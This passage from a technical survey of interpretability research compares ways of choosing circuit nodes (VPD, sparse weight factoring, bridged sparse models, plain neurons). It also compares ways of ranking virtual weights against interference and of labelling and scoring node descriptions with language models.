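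To check the estimates, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number between $g_c$ and 1 and runs the model with the altered weights. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ stays at full strength, while one with $g_c = 0$ can be scaled to anything from 0 to 1. If the estimates are right, the output should hardly change. SPD picks the multipliers at random, while VPD also searches for the ones that change the output most. Suppose two subcomponents push the output by +5 and −5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removed all supposedly unnecessary subcomponents together could miss them. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so VPD treats both as necessary.

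Each component should also be simple, since otherwise the whole model would count as one perfect component. A subcomponent can read only one direction and write only one, but it can still combine two unrelated computations, one for inputs along $V_c$ and one for inputs in the opposite direction. VPD therefore adds a penalty that encourages splitting subcomponents that are needed often.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The 24 decomposed matrices yielded about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. With only the needed ones active, the loss was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the decomposition loses a lot of performance. It is also robust only to limited searches for damaging multipliers. The divergence from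 the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable.

VPD has a clear advantage over transcoders in attention, where its subcomponents can span several heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make the model attend to recent tokens. Their interaction is strong at short distances in several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated this interaction from the weights, except for its sign, which they took from average activations on text. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended substantially to them.

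The number of nodes also depends less on the researcher's settings with VPD than with transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Larger transcoders used nearly all their extra features, partly by splitting broad features into narrower ones. VPD also predicted text better than transcoders with equally few active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same objectives.

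It is less clear that VPD works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The language model succeeded 20% of the time for VPD, no better than guessing, and 62% for their own method, ASPD. ASPD trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output, which is a local objective, and ties each component to a feature that helps to reconstruct the model's activations. Adding the local objective to VPD improved it, but not to the level of ASPD. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* also reports that VPD with its original objective never predicted text well enough for a fair comparison of circuits. The two results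 agree, though both come from developers of competing methods who decomposed one matrix at a time.

### Sparse factors without a selector

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* doesn't estimate which units are needed at each token. The method fits its two sparse factors to the original matrix's output on typical activations $h$, with a limit $K$ on their nonzero entries:

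$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_h \lVert hW - hAB \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert A\rVert_0 + \lVert B\rVert_0 \le K$$

The solver improves $A$ with $B$ fixed, then $B$ with $A$ fixed, and removes excess entries each time. For one matrix in GPT-2, it needed a few thousand tokens of general text to bring the error close to zero, while the competing methods needed about a million.

Without any text, the solver can only minimise the difference between $W$ and $AB$. At 75% sparsity, this gave a relative weight error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to text. But the version fitted to text predicted better when few weights remained, because its limited connections went to directions that the model often uses.

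Errors accumulate when the method replaces many matrices. After it had replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero values further, with the zeros fixed, reduced the loss to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as many tokens. Both models kept about a third of their weights, however, so the result doesn't show that factoring can replace training at the sparsity of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, in which 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

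The units have sparse connections but not necessarily sparse activity. A unit's value is a weighted sum of its inputs, with no threshold to keep it at zero on most tokens, which makes it harder to label. In a circuit for comparing numbers, the strongest activations of four of six highly ranked units were related to numbers, quantities or measurements. The other two units seemed to concern syntax and names. The paper warns against assuming that every unit has a single meaning.

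### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model trained from scratch has readable connections, but its circuits may differ from those of the dense model someone wants to understand. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that translates dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that translates them back.

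Three loss terms tie the models together, in addition to the sparse model's usual loss for predicting text. The first penalises translation errors in both directions. The other two use hybrid runs, in which a text passes through one model up to a certain point and then through the other. One term is for runs that start in the dense model and the other is for runs that start in the sparse model, and both penalise final predictions that differ from the dense model's. Translation alone would only require the two models to hold similar information at each point, but the hybrid runs also require the sparse layers to process it to similar effect.

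Gao and colleagues tested this on four-layer models of Python code. In the sparse model's circuit for closing strings, they found a residual channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave both models a string that began with a double quote, changed the channel to the value it would have after a single quote, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. They also changed a channel that marks lines that should end in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

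The result suggests that the dense model stores the type of quotation mark in a direction that the bridge can find. It doesn't show that the dense model computes or uses this information through the same connections. The researchers chose both channels by hand from circuits found with task data. A bridged model still requires sparse training. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the compute this takes by training the model only on a narrow set of texts, such as texts about deception, but that would again require choosing a task.

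### The case for plain neurons

Using neurons as units requires no second model and leaves the computation unchanged. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace circuits. Cammarata of Goodfire, the company behind VPD, argued more broadly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its evidence for superposition.

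A SwiGLU neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so it can add its output vector or subtract it. Cammarata counts these two signs as separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on which activations one ignores as too weak and on what counts as one job. By comparison, an automated project he started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

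Cammarata argues that many neurons appear to detect a mixture of things because what they detect broadens during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained Inception v1 with newer architectural features, keeping the size and data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version.

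Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped similar patterns. Most neurons had one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a neuron's description, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, so a description can pass the test while being far too broad. The researchers also accept that some neurons mix concepts.

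In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

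This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron can add one concept in many unrelated situations. When tracing a circuit, "adds John" may be enough to interpret the neuron's outgoing edges, but interpreting its incoming edges requires a description of what triggers it. Neurons can be useful even with incomplete descriptions. A companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

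Other results support the standard view. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept consistently respond to others. Different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation, with little overlap. These separate ranges may partly reconcile the findings, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active. A label based on strong activations could then describe a neuron's main function correctly but be wrong for its weaker activations.

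Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model Tigges and colleagues tested has a shared expert, which is always on and which they left intact. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, including the shared expert's, the model needed 12% of them, compared with 7.8% in the original count.

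*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a story in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. The measurements published in November address part of that criticism and make neurons a reasonable first choice for task-free work, at least when they are strongly active. But readable neurons in a dense model still have too many connections to follow, so a researcher needs a way to decide which connections matter.

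| Choice | Node | Edge | Data needed | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Learned feature | Virtual weight, often multiplied by activation | General text for training | Attention patterns, reconstruction errors |
| Jacobian autoencoders | Feature before or after an MLP block | Effect of a small change, averaged over text | General text for training | Changes in edges between inputs, attention |
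| Bilinear layer | Input direction | Strength of its effect on a chosen output | None for the analysis, but the model needs bilinear layers | Which inputs occur, attention patterns |
| VPD | Piece of a weight matrix with one read and one write direction | Interaction between pieces | General text for training | Behaviour lost in the decomposition, scaling to large models |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Unit joining two sparse factors | Nonzero entry in a factor | A little general text, or none | Meaning of the original coordinates, units with several meanings |
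| Bridged sparse model | Neuron or channel of the sparse model | Nonzero weight of the sparse model | General text for training both bridges and sparse model | Whether the dense model uses the same connections |
| Plain neurons | MLP neuron | Direct effect on a later neuron | None for the units, general text for labels | Weak activations, attention, which of many edges matter |

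## Separating working connections from interference

Only some of the connections in a dense model do useful work. The rest are interference weights, the useless or harmful side effects of crowding many nodes into a small space. To trace a circuit, a researcher first has to rank the working connections above the interference.

### How unrelated features get a large weight

A virtual weight is the dot product $d_i \cdot e_j$ of what an earlier feature writes and what a later one reads. In a cross-layer transcoder, $d_i$ is the sum of what the earlier feature writes before the later feature reads. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that a virtual weight is the same for every text. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames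 would do the same. The virtual weights show both connections without any text.

Suppose the residual stream has only two channels. A chess feature writes (1, 0). A later feature that promotes the names of chess pieces reads (0.6, 0.8), and an unrelated feature for tax law reads (0.8, −0.6). The virtual weights are

$$1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times (-0.6) = 0.8$$

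so chess has a stronger connection to tax law than to chess pieces. The two later features read at right angles and so cover the whole space between them. Most vectors that a third feature could write will reach both.

This interference can be harmless. Suppose a board-games feature is active whenever the chess feature is, and writes (0, 2). With both at an activation of 1, the chess-pieces feature receives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 and turns on. The tax feature receives 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and stays off. The 0.8 weight between the chess and tax features never affects the output, so removing it would not lower the training loss. Someone who reads only the weights would still list it as the chess feature's strongest connection.

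### One graph per prompt, and two corrections

Ameisen and colleagues found many such connections in their 18-layer model. One feature promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights lead to features with no clear relation to games. They also checked the connections of 1,000 features involved in addition on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

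A graph for a single prompt avoids most of this interference because it leaves out the weights of inactive features, which contribute nothing. In the largest transcoder for this model, only about 88 of 10 million features are active at a typical token. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was the main reason for studying such graphs. But each graph holds only for its own prompt.

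Restricting the subject matter also helps, although this amounts to choosing a task. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 prompts that add two numbers below 100 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds features for sums ending in 5.

To cover general text, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is the average contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$, counting only tokens where $j$ is active:

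$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 when feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations often mix several meanings, so target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more influence to tokens where $j$ is strongly active:

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

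Suppose the chess feature is active on one token in 100, and the chess-pieces feature is active on exactly those tokens. The weight of 0.6 between them then has an ERA of 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 and a TWERA of 0.6. ERA therefore ranks connections between common features higher, while TWERA corrects for how rare the target is. The weight of 0.8 from chess to tax law scores zero on both, because the tax feature is off whenever the chess feature is on.

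The connections of the game-name feature became much easier to interpret when ranked by TWERA. Another feature for game names and one for Ultimate Frisbee stayed near the top, and many unrelated ones disappeared. However, some connections with extremely small virtual weights also received high scores. TWERA depends so heavily on which features occur together that it does more than remove interference.

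Both corrections also miss inhibition. The board-games feature keeps the tax feature off with a contribution of −1.2, but this connection scores zero because the two are never active together. Inhibition also occurs in real models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. A ranking based on joint activity could therefore omit an important part of how the model decides whether to answer. ERA and TWERA also leave out every path that runs through attention.

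### Tests where the right connections are known

Olah and colleagues compared rankings in a small artificial network whose correct connections they had chosen themselves. The network has to reproduce

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

where $x$ contains 128 features, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $A$ is a mostly empty matrix with about 200 connections out of 16,384 possible ones. But the network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions, so it computes

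$$\hat y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{up}} W_{\mathrm{down}}\, x + b)$$

The product $W_{\mathrm{up}} W_{\mathrm{down}}$ contains the virtual weights, which one can compare with $A$.

Interference can be defined in two ways. The first defines it as the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, so a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. The second classifies whole weights by removing them one at a time. If the loss rises, the weight is real, and if the loss stays the same or falls, the weight is interference. The two definitions can give different results, for instance when a real connection is weaker than its ideal value.

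Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a simpler network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. However, real and interference weights can overlap in size, and then no size cutoff can separate them. Anthropic's researchers had seen signs of this overlap in an earlier one-layer language model, in a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text.

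Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, rebuilt the 128-feature network and ranked its virtual weights by size, ERA, TWERA and how often the two features each weight connects are active together. They also trained a ranking. At each training step, their program picks a random number $k$, mostly keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores, fades out the others, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The trained ranking and a ranking based on gradients were both far better than the four simple ones at finding the important weights. Only the trained ranking also ordered the interference weights sensibly. With the most harmful ones removed, the loss fell below that of the full network. The trained ranking has an advantage in this last test because its training optimises the same loss that the test measures.

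Arora and colleagues object to judging weights by removing them one at a time, because weights can interact. In the chess example, removing only the −1.2 contribution turns the tax feature on, so the connection appears useful. Removing it together with the 0.8 connection leaves the tax feature at zero.

### A small language model written out in full

These tests show that interference can arise, but not that a trained language model has it. Turner, Wu and Batson (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026) looked for it in a very small language model trained on English text and computer code. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation steps, so every direct path through it is a fixed product of matrices. The researchers replaced the MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features, added back the transcoder's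 error, and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, which are the scores the model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities.

The result has about 331 million virtual weights in six families:

| Family | What one weight describes | Millions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | Effect of the current token or its position on the score of a next token | 21.0 |
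| Features to logits | Effect of a transcoder feature on the score of a next token | 16.8 |
| Tokens through attention to logits | Effect of a token or position that one head attends to on the score of a next token | 83.9 |
| Tokens to features | Effect of the current token or its position on a feature | 21.0 |
| Tokens through attention to features | Effect of a token or position that one head attends to on a feature | 83.9 |
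| Query–key | Effect of a pair of tokens or positions on how strongly one head attends | 104.9 |

The original model doesn't store these weights separately, so researchers can remove one only in the expanded version. No single edit to the original parameters would have the same effect.

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without it. If $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit and $p$ lists the model's probabilities for the next token, then

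$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^\top F a\big], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a weight $w$ that leads from a source with activation $s$ straight to the logit of token $j$, it becomes

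$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

Suppose a token adds 2 to the logit of a next token with probability 0.0001, and 0.5 to the logit of another with probability 0.3. Each time the token occurs, the larger weight contributes ½ × 4 × 0.0001, or about 0.0002, and the smaller one contributes ½ × 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.026, which is 130 times as much. A large weight can therefore have little effect if other paths make its target very unlikely.

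To test a weight that leads to a feature, the researchers recalculate the feature's activation without that weight. If the feature is off but would turn on without the weight, the weight counts as effective. Unlike ERA and TWERA, this measure can detect inhibition.

Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when one removes the weight. It is positive if the model predicts worse without it. For a weight that leads straight to a logit, there is an exact formula:

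$$\mathrm{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j=t)\big]$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. If $w$ is positive, the logarithm is negative, because removing the weight frees some probability for other tokens. The term $sw$ applies only when $j$ is the right answer, and makes up for this if $j$ is right often enough.

The word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, appears in capitals in the titles of some academic papers, and the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Only the negative term of the formula applies, so any effect this weight has is harmful. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths lower the score of "utions". Ranked by effectiveness,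 "utions" drops out of the top connections and "E" rises to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Both ends of this connection are vocabulary items, so a badly trained transcoder can't be the explanation. Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight that anyone has demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

### What effectiveness finds and misses

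The largest virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For example, those of a feature for Chinese text lead to the East Asian full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters. The feature's most negative weights suppress tokens from languages written in Latin letters. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes this list.

Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down the list. But some harmful weights remain among the effective ones, because effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the predictions, not whether it improves them.

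The size of a feature's inputs can suggest the wrong mechanism. One feature activates at line breaks in lists of declarations in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from position in the text. Attention carries another positional input that almost exactly cancels them, so the sum is nearly constant. The weights with the most effect are a weak positive one from the line-break token and strongly negative ones from other kinds of white space. Attention also responds to the surrounding code and raises the feature's input on all of these tokens, but the negative weights largely cancel that increase for white space other than line breaks. A circuit drawn from the largest positive weights would have left out this inhibition, which makes the feature specific to line breaks.

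To see how common these patterns are, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families on a billion tokens. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Effectiveness values form a continuous range with no natural cutoff.

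### Why the nodes are the obstacle

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective. Removing 45% raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% by about 0.01, and removing 85% by about 0.07. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1% less probability. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage in every family except negative weights from features to logits.

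The largest of these cuts leaves 15% of the weights, which is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. With only 1% left, roughly the original number, the model predicted much worse.

Turner and colleagues estimated how many weights are worth keeping, to see whether a better ranking could remove more. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Even counting only those whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, the share was still tens of percent of all weights. Helpfulness measures a weight's effect on the loss directly, and ranking by effectiveness already removes about as many weights as this estimate allows before the loss gets worse. They therefore doubt that any other ranking would do much better.

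They attribute the problem to the basis, the set of nodes that the weights connect. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end words can come before any of 1,000 tokens that begin words. Expressing this rule with direct connections between tokens takes a million weights, and because all of them help, no filter should remove them. Adding one intermediate node for "a word has just ended" reduces the number of weights to 2,000.

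The estimate leaves some room for doubt because the most helpful 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness in the sample, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. Keeping only 2.43% would leave about 8 million weights, less than three times the original number of parameters. But finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million. These percentages also come from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they don't show how well a model with only those weights would predict.

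Arora and colleagues found that a trained ranking can be much better than the simple ones, but their network computes something sparse in terms of the features they gave it. If the nodes are wrong, there are still the same million helpful weights to rank, even with a trained ranking.

Jacob Drori's *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* (2025) supports the idea that the nodes matter. Drori trained transcoders, and similar features for attention, together with an on/off switch for every virtual weight and a penalty for each switch left on. In one version for Pythia-70m, the typical feature still had about 100 incoming connections. Drori expects clear gains only with fewer than about 20, and doubts that this version gives much more insight than looking at the largest virtual weights of ordinary features. One cause of the high count is that training splits broad concepts into narrow ones.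 A later feature may need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" where one from "animal" would do. Many of the features also never activated, so this early experiment can't show whether the approach works.

Splitting the weights into components, as in VPD, is another way to change the nodes. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has tested whether this separates circuits from interference in a network where the interference is known. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between such components. Olah and colleagues question whether real weights are simply sums of components, as these methods assume. For example, if two features share one dimension with opposite signs and the network has to double both, a single weight of 2 is enough.

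### Choosing a ranking

Raw virtual weights are a reasonable starting point because they need no text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) keeps only statistical outliers, such as feature connections with weights at least three standard deviations from the average, but reports that these don't always hold across contexts. An outlier test is also less useful when the weights form a bell curve, as those from "IN" roughly do, because few of them stand out.

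TWERA is the most practical way to rank all the connections in a large dense model. It needs one pass over general text, and in the small model, effectiveness gives results quite similar to those of expected attribution. Showing the raw weight next to each score helps catch tiny weights that rank high only because their features often occur together. Large negative weights need a separate list because TWERA gives low scores to the ones that work best.

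Effectiveness is worth the extra computation for connections to logits, where it needs only forward passes, and for all connections in a small model. Turner and colleagues used 537 million tokens to score every weight, and say that for the other families of connections, their measures don't scale well to the largest models. Helpfulness is better suited to checking the few dozen connections that a proposed circuit depends on. Even determining whether a weight's helpfulness is positive or negative can take a lot of text, because most weights help at some tokens and do harm at others. Connections that seem to cancel or duplicate one another should also be removed together.

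Removing the bottom half of a good ranking causes almost no rise in the loss on new text, and the ranking does clearly better than ranking by size. If a ranking passes this test but a node still has hundreds of similar connections near the top, a different filter is unlikely to help, and it is better to group related features or choose other nodes. Weight-sparse training avoids most of the problem but requires training a new model.

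Interference weights remain in the model even when a description leaves them out. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A researcher who wants to explain such failures should keep the weights in the description.

| Ranking | What it takes | Signs that it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
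| Raw virtual weight | Multiplying matrices, no text | Top connections lead to unrelated concepts or to features that are never active together |
| ERA or TWERA | One pass over general text, with statistics for each pair of features | Top connections have tiny virtual weights, or the circuit has no inhibition and predicts activity where the node is silent |
| Effectiveness | Forward passes over a large amount of text, with extra work for connections to features | Removing a highly ranked connection lowers the loss |
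| Helpfulness | A formula for connections to logits, repeated runs without the weight for others | Confidence intervals include zero, or removing several weights together has a very different effect from the sum of removing each |
| Trained ranking or mask | Gradient training with a score for every possible connection, which takes a lot of memory | Many features never activate, or nodes keep a hundred or more connections |

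## Labelling nodes with concepts

A list of strong connections is useful only if the reader knows what the connected nodes represent. Researchers record this in a label, a short description of the node's concept in words or code. A person can label a few dozen nodes by hand, but even a small model has thousands, so language models now write and test most labels.

### From activations to a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million tokens of general web text through a model and recorded where each feature of a sparse autoencoder was active. For each feature, they gave a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens. Delimiters marked the active tokens, and a list after each passage gave their activation strengths. The language model wrote one short description as the feature's label. For example, passages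 containing "return", "retreat" and "circle back" produced a label about words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. A second language model then tested the label on other passages. Writing labels for a million features cost about $200.

The text used to label nodes has to contain what they respond to. In one large autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired on 10 million tokens of text. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never fired.

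*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, adapted the procedure to one of Gao and colleagues' sparse Python models. The usual prompts produced labels such as "snippets of code", which fit every passage the model processes. A prompt written for Python gave more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". The team also simplified the sample code, because comments and names containing words unknown to the model had made the strongest activations unreadable.

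Both positive and negative activations carry meaning in this model, so each node gets two labels. For example, one node is most positive at the keyword "for" and most negative at the function name "sorted", so a label based only on its highest values would miss "sorted". The labels cover every MLP neuron and residual channel, but Lin and colleagues warn that they have not fully validated them.

### Precision, recall and easy tests

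A label can be too broad, too narrow, or both. Suppose the bracket neuron from the opening example runs over 10,000 tokens of code. It is active on 250 of them: 150 opening brackets in ordinary code, where its value is 6, and 100 semicolons, where its value is 2. The text also has 50 opening brackets inside comments, where the neuron is silent. Someone labels it "opening brackets". The label fits 200 tokens, and the neuron is active on 150 of those:

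$$\text{precision} = \frac{150}{200} = 0.75, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{150}{250} = 0.6$$

Precision is the share of label-matching tokens on which the node is active, and the comments lower it. Recall is the share of the node's active tokens that fit the label, and the semicolons lower it. Two common scores combine precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the 150 tokens that fit the label and activate the node by the 300 that do at least one of these, which gives 0.5.

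An easier test can hide both faults. The neuron's strongest activations are all on brackets in ordinary code, so testing only those raises recall to 1. If the inactive examples are a random sample, only about 1 in 200 is a bracket in a comment. With equal numbers of strong and inactive examples, precision is then above 0.99, even though the label is wrong on half of the 300 tokens.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores for this kind of leniency. They made correct concepts too narrow by deleting a random half of each concept's examples, or too broad by adding examples that didn't belong. A useful score should fall in both cases. The only five that passed were F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall failed when used on its own, and so did correlation when computed on a mixture of top and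 random examples, which is a standard way to test labels for language models. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as a minimum requirement.

When nobody has marked where a concept occurs, a language model has to judge whether the label fits. Researchers have turned this judgement into several tests:

| Test | What the scoring model does | What a good score can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the node's activation at every token, for comparison with the real values | How the label does on the many passages outside a small sample |
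| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the node | Which token is responsible |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label | Whether the label describes the right context |
| Intervention scoring | Judges how well the label fits text written with the node altered, compared with ordinary text | What activates the node |

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. They recommend using more than one test. A label that names the right word but not its context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

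### Strong activations or the whole range

Labels written from only the strongest examples tend to be short and specific. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, these labels were better at ruling out inactive passages but missed more of the weaker activations. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. This difference can't be detected in a study that uses only the strongest examples to both write and test its labels.

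Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The label "the Titanic" describes only its strong activations, so a label for the whole range would have to be something like "sea travel and technology of that era".

The better choice depends on which activations the network uses. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in their mixture-of-experts model have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. For such neurons, it makes sense to write one label for each extreme. This pattern may also help explain why Paulo and colleagues found neurons much harder to label than autoencoder features. Counting only the most active neurons at each token improved the neurons' scores, but they stayed below those of the features. In a weight-sparse model, weaker activations can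 matter too, so it is safer to use examples from several percentiles at both ends. Scoring each percentile band separately then shows at which activation levels the label is no longer accurate.

### What activates a node and what it does

Most labels describe the inputs that activate a node. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose activating inputs have no simple description. Its label scored 0.6 on detection, where guessing would score about 0.5. But activating the feature makes the model write words related to reputation.

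Intervention scoring is meant for such nodes. The researchers let the model continue a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature altered, and calculate

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

where $z$ is the label and $p$ is the probability that a scoring model gives it after reading the text. If the log probability of "words about reputation" is −10 after the altered text and −13 after the ordinary text, the score is 3. Comparisons are fair only between interventions that change the model's predictions equally. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat the same words every time, which is easy to describe but reveals little. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some nodes that look unreadable from their inputs are readable from their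 effects.

The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author is a similar case. Shone and Dunlap note that an automated description of its inputs doesn't mention John. In their second article, they chose neurons using both input descriptions and the tokens that each neuron's output promotes. These neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

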